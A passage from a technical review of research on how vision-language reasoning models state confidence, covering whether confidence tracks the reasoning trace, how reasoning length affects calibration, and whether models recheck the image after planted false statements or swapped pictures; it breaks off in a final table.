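Kumaran and colleagues offer a possible reason for the small effect. In their text-only model, a simple decoder could recover about 75% of the variation in stated confidence from the internal activity just after the answer, but only about 20% from the activity just before it. Changing the earlier activity had no effect on stated confidence. They conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question after the answer is written. If vision-language models do the same, they could judge the answer from the picture, the question and the answer itself, and the trace would matter mostly through the answer it led to. This would be compatible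 with Welch and colleagues' finding that masking answer mentions in the trace has a large effect on token probability, since token probability is a different signal from stated confidence.

### Confidence before and after "wait"

The third test uses the model's expressions of doubt. Yang and colleagues searched the traces for phrases such as "wait", "let me recheck" and "I made a mistake". At least one appeared in 22.5% of the base model's traces and 57.2% of those from VL-Calibration. For each phrase, they made two shortened traces, one ending just before the phrase and the other at the end of the sentence that followed. They attached the original final answer to both and measured confidence.

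Stated confidence did not systematically fall. It changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases for the base model and 49.0% for VL-Calibration. In one example, the base model's reasoning contained six expressions of hesitation, but it gave a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 9 out of 10.

Hesitation may not always be a reason for lower confidence. The test holds the final answer fixed, and a "wait" often comes just before a correction. If the model first reads a bar on a chart as 40, hesitates, and changes it to 60, its confidence in an answer based on 60 should rise. A fairer test would separate hesitations that lead towards the final answer from those that cast doubt on it. The example with six hesitations is harder to explain this way, but it is a single case.

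Studies of text-only models give mixed evidence on whether hesitation words are a useful signal. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) looked for phrases in the traces of seven models that predicted the probability of the chosen answer. After they removed common words, "correct answer wait let" went with higher confidence and "perhaps mistake wait let check" with lower. Because "wait" appears in both phrases, a user will learn little about a model's confidence by counting how often it occurs.

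Ozaki and colleagues then told the models to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence. ECE fell in six models and stayed the same in the seventh. They take this as evidence that the phrases cause overconfidence. However, telling the models to use the same phrases also lowered ECE in five of the seven, so adding an instruction, rather than avoiding the phrases, may have caused much of the drop. Telling one model to use the phrases also cut its accuracy from 66.0% to 24.5%.

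*Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) reports a closer connection between stated confidence and reasoning. Text-only models trained to state a confidence score wrote longer answers with phrases such as "let me double-check" when their confidence was low, and shorter, more decisive ones when it was high. Harder questions could explain both the lower confidence and the longer answers. But in Yoon and colleagues' editing experiment, removing expressions of doubt made a text-only model more overconfident, which suggests that the words themselves can sometimes affect stated confidence.

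### The Trajectory-Grounding Score

To measure how far confidence depends on the trace, Yang and colleagues propose two scores that compare average stated confidence under different conditions. If the model gives each score $c$ from 0 to 10 a probability $P(c)$, its average confidence is

$$\mu = \sum_{c=0}^{10} \frac{c}{10}\, P(c).$$

TGS-self is the difference between $\mu$ with the model's own trace $\tau$ visible and $\mu$ with all of it hidden:

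$$\text{TGS-self} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu(\tau) - \mu(\tau_{\text{masked}})\bigr].$$

TGS-pair compares a good trace with one that contains a single planted error:

$$\text{TGS-pair} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu(\tau_{\text{good}}) - \mu(\tau_{\text{bad}})\bigr].$$

A large model wrote the good traces after being given the correct answer. For the bad ones, a smaller model changed one visual detail, such as a colour or a count, or inserted one reasoning error, while a simple rule changed the final answer. The set has about 18,300 pairs for each kind of error. This is a better test than the earlier rewordings because the altered text is actually wrong. The table shows averages over ten benchmarks.

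| Model | ECE | TGS-self | TGS-pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.432 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| VL-Calibration 4B | 0.116 | −0.012 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.402 | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| VL-Calibration 8B | 0.081 | −0.018 | 0.065 |

A planted error lowered stated confidence by only 5 to 8 percentage points. InternVL3.5-8B gave a similar result (0.069), although its language model also comes from the Qwen family. Visual errors had the smallest effect, which is the best evidence for Yang and colleagues' view. It shows that a model's own context can misdescribe the picture while its stated confidence stays almost the same.

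Two features of the test make the small numbers weaker evidence for this view. First, when the planted error is in the description or the reasoning, the final answer is still correct. A model that checks the answer directly against the picture would be right to stay confident, yet it would get a TGS-pair near zero. In the 8B models, the score was much higher for changed answers than for the other two kinds of error. Second, the errors are subtle, and a model can't lower its confidence over an error it doesn't notice. The typical visual edit changed 1.6% of the words, and when another model compared both versions side by side, it picked the faulty one only 72% to 76% of the time (guessing would give 50%).

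TGS-self is harder to interpret because it averages over rises and falls. Suppose half of a model's traces are sound and raise its confidence from 0.7 to 0.9, while the other half are flawed and lower it from 0.7 to 0.5. TGS-self is then zero, even though every trace changed the model's confidence. A score near zero could therefore mean that traces have little effect on confidence, or that sound traces raise it and flawed ones lower it.

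The positive scores measure how far stated confidence rises when the model has access to the trace, which is close to the question of whether reasoning inflates confidence. The rise was 4 percentage points for the 4B model and 8 for the 8B model. Even if none of that rise was justified, it would explain only about a tenth of the smaller model's ECE and a fifth of the larger one's, so most of the overconfidence was there without the trace. The comparison leaves the final answer in view, so it can't capture any confidence that reasoning adds by changing the answer.

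### Does calibration training weaken the link?

Yang and colleagues describe the effect of calibration training in two different ways. In the main text, they write that it can make confidence even less dependent on the reasoning trace. In the appendix, they extend the swapping test to other methods, including ConfTuner and RLCR, and write in the captions that calibration training reduces this independence but does not remove it.

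Both statements may be true, because the main text bases its figures on VL-Calibration, which the appendix comparison does not include. At 8B, the share of visual swaps that made little difference rose from 64–73% in the base model to 70–79% after VL-Calibration, a much smaller increase than at 4B.

Part of the larger increase could come from how the test handles two scores. For VL-Calibration, Yang and colleagues average the divergence of the visual score and that of the reasoning score. If a new description changes the visual score by 0.18 and doesn't change the reasoning score, as one might want, the average is 0.09 and the swap counts as little change. The base model has only one score, so its change isn't reduced by averaging. In the hesitation test, which used only VL-Calibration's reasoning score, confidence changed more often in the calibrated model than in the base model.

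The Trajectory-Grounding Scores avoid some of these problems. TGS-self fell at both model sizes by more than the uncertainty in the estimates, although a fall towards zero can be read in the two ways described above. The drop in TGS-pair is too small to mean much at 4B (0.059 to 0.053) but is more convincing at 8B. The clearest drop was on GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, where the 8B model's TGS-pair went from 0.145 to 0.011. VL-Calibration probably weakens the link between trace and confidence on some tasks, but the evidence doesn't support the same conclusion about calibration training in general.

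Stated confidence does not necessarily become less accurate when it depends less on the reasoning. On the ten main benchmarks, VL-Calibration's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones far better than the base model's, with an average AUROC of 0.764 against 0.537 at the 4B model size. Stated confidence can predict correctness from the picture and the question even if it is a poor measure of the quality of the reasoning. It can still mislead users who take a high number as an endorsement of the reasoning steps.

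### What trained confidence follows instead

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, studied what models learn when trained to predict their own accuracy. They used ten small text-only models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. The models didn't reason, and a small added component read their confidence from internal activity before they answered, so this is not stated confidence in the usual sense, but it isolates what this kind of training can teach.

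Before training, the models' stated estimates had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of the training set. Yax and colleagues then compared the trained confidence with consistency, which they define for a question with $M$ options as

$$\text{Con} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's answer probabilities. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when the model always picks the same one. It takes no account of which option is correct. If a model gives 97% to one wrong option out of four and 1% to each of the others, its accuracy on that question is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88.

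On medical questions, the trained confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model was badly overconfident on questions where it reliably chose the same wrong answer, and it never predicted an accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). When Yax and colleagues tested models trained on arithmetic on science or medicine, the models' confidence followed consistency again. Across all the models, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence followed consistency.

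If vision-language models learn in the same way, training will help least with images that consistently mislead them. Half of VL-Calibration's visual target has this weakness because it rewards low entropy in a description equally whether the description is right or wrong. The other half only tests whether the description depends on the image, and a misreading can pass that test too.

VL-Calibration's results on less familiar tasks fit this account. Yang and colleagues found that the training slightly worsened the 4B model's ECE on GQA (0.200 to 0.223) and on MM-Vet, a broader test of visual skills (0.317 to 0.352). The 8B model's ECE improved on both, but its AUROC did not, so the training had lowered the model's confidence without making that confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

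## Whether longer reasoning raises or lowers confidence

Two published results on reasoning length seem to conflict, but both can be right because they rest on different comparisons. Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, compared long and short traces on different questions and found that language models state lower confidence after longer traces. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, kept the questions the same and changed the thinking budget, the number of tokens a model may use for reasoning. They found that a model becomes more overconfident with a larger budget.

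Suppose a model usually uses 200 reasoning tokens on an easy question and 2,000 on a hard one, and that doubling the number of tokens always raises its confidence by 0.03.

| Question | Usual trace | Confidence | Doubled trace | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 200 tokens | 0.95 | 400 tokens | 0.98 |
| Hard | 2,000 tokens | 0.70 | 4,000 tokens | 0.73 |

Across these four replies, confidence is much lower in the longer traces, even though more thinking raised confidence on both questions. Going from 200 to 2,000 tokens is about 3.3 doublings, which add 0.10 to confidence, so the model's confidence on the hard question would have been about 0.60 after only 200 tokens. Difficulty lowers confidence by 0.35, and the extra thinking offsets 0.10 of that. The 0.03 increase per doubling isn't necessarily overconfidence, since accuracy may rise by as much or more.

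### Longer traces on harder questions

Zeng and colleagues studied trace length on difficult multiple-choice science questions without images. Longer traces went with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, and confidence fell most steeply in DeepSeek-R1, the largest reasoning model they tested. Welch and colleagues made the same kind of comparison in vision-language models and found that longer traces went with lower token-based confidence. A long trace is therefore a useful sign that a question is hard for the model, but these comparisons don't show that a shorter trace would have left the model more confident.

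The expected calibration error (ECE) was roughly flat for traces of up to 10,000 tokens. Above that, it rose modestly in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, but not in DeepSeek-R1. Zeng and colleagues suggest that extremely long reasoning may itself increase overconfidence. Alternatively, the questions that lead a small model to write 10,000 tokens may be ones it can rarely answer. Accuracy would then drop further than confidence regardless of trace length. Both explanations are consistent with this study's design.

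Reasoning-trained models write longer traces than ordinary ones, so the effects of training and length are easy to confuse. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.411 for the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B and 0.217 for a version fine-tuned on reasoning traces, which was also far more accurate. On factual questions that both models attempted, accuracy was almost the same (17.4% and 17.5%), but the ECE was worse after fine-tuning, at 0.640 compared with 0.591 before. Longer reasoning may improve calibration less when a question depends on knowing a fact, but training could equally explain the difference.

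### Giving a model more time on the same question

Lacombe and colleagues used 300 statements from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports, in which scientists label each claim with low, medium, high or very high confidence. They hid the labels and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to predict them, with thinking budgets from 0 to 24,576 tokens. They also tested it on expert ratings of the strength of evidence that various substances and exposures cause cancer.

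On the climate statements, the model overestimated the experts' confidence by 6% without thinking and by 21.3% with a budget of 384 tokens. On the cancer ratings, this overestimate rose from 15.6% to 35.6% with a budget of 320 tokens. Accuracy on the climate statements rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum budget.

This is good evidence that thinking can make a model's judgements worse, but "confidence" here means the model's guess at how sure the experts were, not how sure it was of its own answer. The model could label a claim "very high" while being quite unsure of the label. Lacombe and colleagues also varied the thinking budget of only one model, and the largest increases they quote come from budgets below 400 tokens.

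*Reasoning about Uncertainty* addresses the question more directly, because it asks models how sure they are of their own answers. It tested o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On average across the five benchmarks, accuracy and calibration both improved with more effort, although according to its abstract, models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, accuracy rose only slightly, and the ECE rose by more than accuracy did.

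The strongest evidence that extra thinking inflates confidence comes from questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy is zero in every bin there, so the ECE is simply the average stated confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|0 - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr| = \overline{\text{conf}}.$$

Confidence rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude between low and high effort. None of that increase was justified. But thinking never helped on these questions, and the result doesn't show how confidence changed when the model was right. High effort also produced more replies in the wrong format, so the sets of scored answers may differ slightly.

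The effect of extra reasoning also depends on what the model is asked to do. In another test, a fresh copy of the model read the first copy's trace and gave a new confidence in the same answer. When asked to look for flaws, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 became less overconfident, but Claude became more overconfident. A neutral request to reason about uncertainty slightly worsened average calibration.

In other text-only tests, longer reasoning had limited benefits. Yoon and colleagues saw no consistent improvement when they forced a model to continue its reasoning, and GPT-5 did best on ConfidenceBench at standard effort.

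### A study whose figures contradict its title

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* claims in its subtitle that larger reasoning budgets induce overconfidence. It attributes this to hypothesis lock-in, in which a model settles on an answer early and every later step makes that answer seem better supported. This resembles implicit answer conditioning. If the answer never changes, accuracy stays the same at every budget, so any rise in confidence adds to overconfidence.

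The experiment used 47 text-only questions with tempting wrong answers. One question was whether all C are A, given that all A are B and all B are C. Llama-3.1-8B answered them under four prompts that called for increasing amounts of reasoning, and then stated its confidence. The last column gives average confidence, which is the sum of accuracy and overconfidence.

| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Overconfidence | Average confidence |
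|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.493 | 0.954 |
| Two or three sentences | 0.732 | 0.249 | 0.981 |
| Step-by-step solution | 0.653 | 0.336 | 0.989 |
| Several approaches, with checking | 0.739 | 0.245 | 0.984 |

Confidence rose by only 3 percentage points between no reasoning and the most thorough reasoning, while accuracy rose by 28, so overconfidence halved. The model must have changed many of its answers, which contradicts the lock-in explanation. Overconfidence rose between the second and third prompts, but mostly because accuracy fell.

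The paper bases its claim of drift on the ECE, which it gives as 0.044, 0.104, 0.050 and 0.015 for the four prompts. These values can't be right, because overconfidence can never be larger than the ECE. The other figures are also uncertain, because only 574 of 1,368 replies were usable and the paper acknowledges that unsure models may be more likely to give unusable replies. The paper tested a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, only without reasoning. The study therefore offers little support for the view that longer reasoning causes overconfidence.

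### Confidence before and after working on a question

Another way to measure the effect of reasoning is to ask for confidence twice, before the model starts and after it has answered. In the terms of *CALIBER*, the first depends only on the question $x$, and the second also on the trace $z$ and the answer $\hat{y}$. With $c = 1$ for a correct answer, the two probabilities are linked:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[P(c=1 \mid x, z, \hat{y}) \,\big|\, x\bigr] = P(c=1 \mid x).$$

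If a model solves a question 70% of the time, its confidence before it reasons should be 0.70. After reasoning, its confidence might be 0.85 for three traces in four and 0.25 for the fourth, which still averages 0.70. The first estimate already allows for the reasoning to come, so a model that is well calibrated at both points should become more confident in some answers and less confident in others, but not more confident on average.

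*CALIBER* reports confidence before and after reasoning only for models that it trained to state both. On mathematics, the confidence of its 7-billion-parameter model rose from 0.785 to 0.835 when the answer was right and fell from 0.626 to 0.545 when it was wrong. Weighted by accuracy, the model's average confidence hardly changed (about 0.75 to 0.77). The average confidence of its 30-billion-parameter model fell from about 0.93 to 0.83, close to its accuracy of 0.82. Reasoning can therefore lower confidence, but a model without this training might behave differently.

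*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) made the comparison in models without such training, again using only text. The table shows the results for the two proprietary models.

| Model | Questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Factual | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
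| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Factual | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

In five open models, the ECE fell in 14 of 15 comparisons and the AUROC rose in all 15, usually by a few hundredths. Higher accuracy can't explain the lower ECE, because both confidence scores refer to the same answers. Working through a question evidently gives a model some information about whether its answer is right, especially in mathematics.

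Kale doesn't report average confidence, so the direction of the change is unknown. The prompts also differed. The first told the model to consider the difficulty of the problem and how it might fail, while the second asked only for a number. Kale used the default settings, and according to Wang and Rambow, GPT-5.4 has no separate reasoning phase by default. The effect may therefore come from writing out a solution or from having an answer to judge, and it provides little evidence about longer reasoning.

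### What carries over to images

*Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes calibration in reasoning models that handle images as comparatively underexplored. Wang and Rambow's tangram test appears to be the only published experiment that varies reasoning effort on images and records stated confidence. Calibration improved slightly, and both models remained overconfident. The table shows their accuracy, based on 168 choices in each condition.

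| Model and condition | No reasoning | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, description only | 50.6% | 52.4% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.4, may ask questions | 52.4% | 60.7% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, description only | 24.4% | 26.2% | 15.5% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, may ask questions | 17.3% | 30.4% | 31.0% |

With a fixed description and picture, more reasoning brought no clear benefit, and high effort seems to have hurt the smaller model. Accuracy rose only when the models could ask for more information. Wang and Rambow suggest that reasoning helps models gather and combine evidence through conversation. That fits GPT-5.4, which asked more questions as its effort increased. But GPT-5.4-Mini asked almost none at high effort and still improved by about 14 percentage points, so something else about the interactive format must have helped it.

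The tangram pictures were sharp, so the experiment doesn't show what extra thinking does when the image itself is poor. In principle, there is a limit to how much it can help. Let $Y$ be what a blurred object really is, $X$ the image, $Q$ the question and $T$ the reasoning trace. If the model can't take another photograph or look anything up, it writes the trace from the image, the question and what it already knows. The trace then adds no information about the object:

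$$I(Y; X, T \mid Q) = I(Y; X \mid Q).$$

Suppose that, of all house numbers that look like a particular blur, 60% are 8 and 40% are 3. Longer reasoning can't make a model right more than 60% of the time from the blur alone. It can still help a model that falls short of that limit, such as one that answers 3 half the time. It can also help the model use other parts of the picture. If the neighboring houses are clearly numbered 6 and 10, a model that works out the sequence can be nearly certain of the 8. Without such clues, a model whose confidence averages above 60% is overconfident, however long it reasons.

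The text-only results suggest that longer reasoning may help with a clear diagram that requires a calculation, since this resembles the GPQA questions, where more effort improved both accuracy and calibration. It may worsen calibration on a blurred number with no clues around it. That is more like an obscure fact the model doesn't know, as in SimpleQA, where extra effort raised the calibration error more than it raised accuracy. Welch and colleagues similarly warn that reasoning can converge on a confident conclusion even if the visual evidence is unclear.

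The increase in stated confidence could still be small. Yang and colleagues found that stated confidence in vision-language models changes little when parts of the trace are replaced or removed. They didn't vary the length of the reasoning, but if removing parts of the trace has little effect, doubling its length may also have little effect. Small models also often state about 90% confidence on dark or foggy images before any reasoning, which leaves little room for an increase. For these models, it may matter more whether longer reasoning ever lowers stated confidence.

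## Whether models check their reasoning against the image

Longer reasoning can correct a misread image only if the model rechecks the image. Suppose a model misreads 30% of a set of blurred road signs in its first sentence, and its confidence after reasoning is always 0.95. If it never rechecks, it is right 70% of the time, so its overconfidence is 0.25. Catching half of its misreadings would raise its accuracy to 85% and reduce its overconfidence to 0.10. The image tokens normally stay available while the model writes, so it could recheck at any point. Several experiments suggest that open models often don't, but researchers disagree about why.

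### Fading attention to the image

The most common explanation is that models pay less attention to the image as they write. A transformer uses attention to draw on earlier tokens when it produces a new one. Each of its many attention heads gives every earlier token $i$ a weight

$$a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})},$$

where $q_t$ and $k_i$ are vectors of length $d$ that the model computes from the current token and the earlier one. The weights add up to 1, so the sum over the image tokens is the image's share of attention.

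Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave an early statement of this view in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*. They compared eight reasoning-trained models with the ordinary Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. On five perception tests, the reasoning-trained models hallucinated more, describing things the image didn't show. They also gave less attention to the image. To vary the length of the reasoning within one model, the researchers found the direction in its internal activity that separated long reasoning traces from short ones, and pushed the activity along it. As the traces got longer, attention moved from the image to the instructions.

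However, accuracy usually rose with reasoning length before it fell, and it peaked at shorter lengths on perception tests than on mathematical ones. Models did worse on both kinds of test when the thinking block was empty. The results are therefore evidence against very long reasoning about simple visual questions, not against reasoning in general.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Chain*, also found lower attention to the image in reasoning-trained models. When a reasoning trace contained a hallucination, the answer usually did too, and when the trace had none, the answer almost always had none either. The researchers describe this analysis as causal, but easy images would produce traces and answers free of hallucinations even if neither affected the other.

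In *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2026) tracked attention throughout the replies of eight models. Attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of tokens and then declined, while attention to the model's own text kept rising.

### What attention weights can and cannot show

Part of this decline is arithmetic. If a model spread its attention evenly over 1,000 image tokens, 100 instruction tokens and whatever it had written so far, the image's share would fall from 91% at the start to 32% after 2,000 tokens of reasoning. An attention weight also measures only how much of a token's content a head mixes in, and later layers may ignore that content. A model can also use the image without attending to it directly, because the tokens it wrote early on carry visual information in their internal representations.

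Sammani and Deligiannis acknowledge that attention may not measure causal contribution, so they also deleted every image token partway through the reply. The table shows the accuracy of two Qwen3-VL models on LogicVista (visual logic puzzles), WeMath (mathematics) and HallusionBench.

| Image deleted after | LogicVista, 32B | LogicVista, 8B | WeMath, 8B | HallusionBench, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
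| 50 tokens | 27.9% | 34.4% | 64.6% | 73.9% |
| 100 tokens | 35.5% | 42.9% | 69.9% | 73.6% |
| 200 tokens | 46.0% | 49.1% | 71.7% | 73.9% |
| Never | 51.6% | 50.9% | 72.3% | 73.8% |

On the logic puzzles, early access to the image clearly matters much more than later access. The larger model still lost more than five points when the image was removed after 200 tokens, so it was using the image well into its reasoning. The flat results on HallusionBench mean little at 200 tokens, because few replies of normal length there seem to have run that long.

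Deleting the image shows whether a model needs it to reach its normal accuracy, but not whether the model checks its reasoning against it. A late deletion would not lower the accuracy of a model that never returns to the image, or of one that has already checked everything.

Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, point out that attention to the image also fades in models that answer directly, so the fading is not specific to reasoning models. They divided R1-Onevision's reasoning traces into ordinary steps and associative ones, in which the model moves from what it sees to what it would expect. Hallucinations were about five times as common in the associative steps. Penalising words with uncertain support in the image during those steps cut the model's hallucination rate by 30%. This suggests that hallucination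 depends on the kind of reasoning as well as its length.

### Planting a false observation

A more direct test is to put a mistake in the model's reasoning and see whether the model corrects it. Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, did this with ten open reasoning models and 3,000 questions, split equally among natural scenes, charts, and math problems printed as images. They wrote the first sentence of the model's reasoning and let the model continue. For a photograph of a tennis player in black shorts, the planted sentence was "The tennis player's shorts are blue."

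Each question also had a version with a true sentence and one with a neutral sentence about examining the image carefully. The researchers scored a model only on questions it got right both without a planted sentence and with the true one, so a failure after the false sentence can't mean the question was too hard. They call a right answer after the false sentence a recovery. They also replaced each picture with text containing the same fact, and compared recovery on the questions a model could solve in both forms. The table shows averages over the ten models.

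| Result | Natural scenes | Charts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after the neutral sentence | 94.3% | 96.0% | 93.6% |
| Right after the false sentence (recovery) | 49.8% | 69.1% | 77.6% |
| Gave the answer the false sentence implied | 46.0% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Recovery from the image, paired questions | 50% | 69% | 78% |
| Recovery from text, paired questions | 86% | 79% | 87% |

The neutral sentence did little harm, so the damage comes from the false claim rather than the interference itself. Recovery rates varied widely between models. On natural scenes, Gemma-4-26B recovered 84% of the time and ERNIE-4.5-VL 16%. Recovery may be higher on charts and in mathematics because a false number often leads to an odd result, whereas the wrong color for a pair of shorts is as plausible as the right one.

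Recovery was no better when a model had been nearly certain of its answer. It averaged 47.5% on scenes where the model, without help, had given the right answer a probability above 0.99. This subset is small for some models (25 questions for Kimi-VL). These models also normally reason before answering, so the probability of the final answer may partly reflect agreement with their own trace, as in implicit answer conditioning. Correct answers from all ten models without help are a better sign that a picture was clear, but recovery on those 544 questions was still only 56.5%.

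The gap between text and images shows that models don't simply accept whatever their reasoning contains. Qwen3.5-9B recovered 40% of the time from pictures of scenes and 95% from descriptions. The full 36-point gap on scenes is probably too large, though. In the half of the set with records, about a fifth of the descriptions had left out the relevant fact, and a clause stating it was added later. The gap was 49 points on the questions with an added clause and 31 on the others. One model, Qwen3.6-35B, instead recovered more often from images than from text, on both scenes and charts.

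Starting the false claim with "Looking at the image" usually lowered recovery. On the mathematical problems, recovery in Qwen3.5-9B fell from 86% to 51%. Models seem less likely to check the image when the trace already says they have looked at it, which is a problem for anyone who treats such phrases as evidence of care.

Moving the false sentence from the reasoning to the user's message had opposite effects in different models. On natural scenes, Kimi-VL's recovery rose from 17% to 64%, while Gemma's fell from 84% to 37%. A model's reliance on its own reasoning is therefore distinct from its deference to the user. Recovery rose slowly with model size. In the Qwen3.5 family, it was 14% on scenes at 2 billion parameters, 37% at both 4 and 9 billion, and 50% at 35 billion.

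These results may not extend to closed models. Zhao and colleagues gave models misleading captions or wrong reasoning traces, and accuracy dropped substantially in open models trained by reinforcement learning. Closed models failed in similar ways but were much more robust. The fine-tuned open models struggled more with wrong traces than with wrong captions, which fits the idea that they continue whatever text appears where their own reasoning would go. Training on misleading examples helped mainly against the captions.

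### Swapping the picture

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, changed the image and left the reasoning alone. They built 800 pairs of nearly identical pictures, mostly mathematical diagrams and exam figures, that give different answers to the same question. After a model had reasoned about the first picture, they added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again", replaced the picture with the second one, and let the model continue. A model that actually rechecked the image would detect that its reasoning no longer fitted.

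The table shows accuracy on the second picture when the model saw it from the start, when it replaced the first picture after the model wrote "wait", and when a user asked the model to look again after the swap.

| Model | From the start | After its own "wait" | After a user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.1% | 46.6% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 76.0% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 81.1% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
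| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 88.8% | 34.1% | 85.4% |

Across all the pairs Shi and colleagues tested, reasoning-trained models lost between 1.1 and 2.7 times as much accuracy as ordinary ones. Their report that reasoning-trained models were nearly three times as vulnerable describes the three largest Qwen3-VL pairs. Trace length probably explains part of the difference, since accuracy rose steadily as the researchers kept less of the original trace.

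Pictures don't normally change in the middle of a reply, so relying on earlier reasoning is usually sensible, and the test is harsher than ordinary use. But a model that writes something like "let me check the image again" should still check it. The models recovered after a user's request, which shows that they could read the new picture despite the old reasoning.

Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Recompute or Reuse?*, used the same pairs to find out which part of the old reasoning carries the old answer. They tested 16 models on pairs where the model could answer both versions correctly. For the new picture's answer $y$ and the old one's answer $y^-$, they measured the model's preference as

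$$m = \ell(y) - \ell(y^-),$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability of an answer's tokens. Deleting the observations, numbers and deductions from the old trace raised $m$ by 2.07 on average, which makes the new answer's typical token probability about eight times larger relative to the old one's. Deleting only the statement of the final answer raised it by 0.07, a factor of 1.08.

This may also be why masking the answer had little effect in Welch and colleagues' test on MathVista, one of the sources of these picture pairs.

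Old reasoning could still influence models after they corrected their answers. Once models had switched to the right answer, Fan and colleagues removed the new supporting evidence from their replies, left the new picture in place, and let them continue. The models returned to the old answer 69% of the time, while models that had never had the old reasoning trace gave that answer 7% of the time.

The researchers then blocked five Qwen models from attending to the old trace while the models worked out a new answer. The share of old answers fell from 39% to 4%, but the share of correct new ones rose only from 35% to 54%. With the trace blocked, more than 40% of replies matched neither answer, so a model that can't attend to its earlier reasoning may still misread the image.

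### Do misled models stop looking?

Shi and colleagues attribute the failures to weak attention. After the model's own "wait", attention to the image rose about half as much as it did after a user's request. However, attention was lower before the user's request, which exaggerates the contrast. In one layer of the largest reasoning model, the image's attention score rose from 1.35 to 2.41 after the model's own "wait" and from 0.65 to 2.85 after the request. In another layer, the final scores were almost identical (1.20 and 1.21). Such small differences in the level of attention do not easily explain accuracies as far apart as 34% and 85%.

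Lyu and colleagues found even less support for the attention explanation. They measured attention over the first 100 tokens after the false sentence in four models. In nine of twelve combinations of model and subject, attention did not clearly differ between the traces that recovered and those that didn't. Misled models also still concentrated attention on the relevant object. In MiMo-VL-7B, attention was 3.9 times as dense on that object as on the rest of the image when the model gave the false answer, and 3.8 times when it recovered. InternVL3.5-8B did show a difference, with a ratio of 1.5 when it gave the false answer and 3.1 when it recovered.

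Misled models rarely questioned the claim. Two language models labelled a sample of 3,000 traces. Among the traces that ended in the false answer, one labeller found a mention of the conflict with the image in 2% and the other in 7%. In most traces where the model recovered, it used the correct fact without mentioning the false one.

The two accounts may apply at different points in a trace. Lyu and colleagues measured roughly the part of the trace where Sammani and Deligiannis found that image attention is highest. A model can evidently attend to the image at that stage and still accept a false statement about it. The study by Lyu and colleagues can't rule out that fading attention makes this problem worse a thousand tokens later.

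Attempts to increase attention to the image fit this reading. Shi and colleagues doubled the attention weights on image tokens after the swap, and the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking rose from 36.6% to 54.8%. Lyu and colleagues tried two ways of strengthening image attention after their planted sentence, and recovery changed by between −2.7 and +4.7 percentage points. The two studies used different models and exact methods, so the position in the trace is only one possible reason for the different results.

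Lyu and colleagues also added "Let me check this condition against the image" after the planted sentence. This raised recovery on natural scenes in all ten models, by 2 to 15 points. But it also led some models to treat correct information as doubtful. On charts, Qwen3.6-35B's recovery fell by 14.5 points, and when the planted sentence was true, the model kept only 80% of its right answers.

Fine-tuning worked best. The researchers trained two models on examples in which the reasoning checks a false sentence against the picture and corrects it. For comparison, they trained copies of the models on the same questions with true sentences.

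| Model | Before training | Trained on true sentences | Trained on corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
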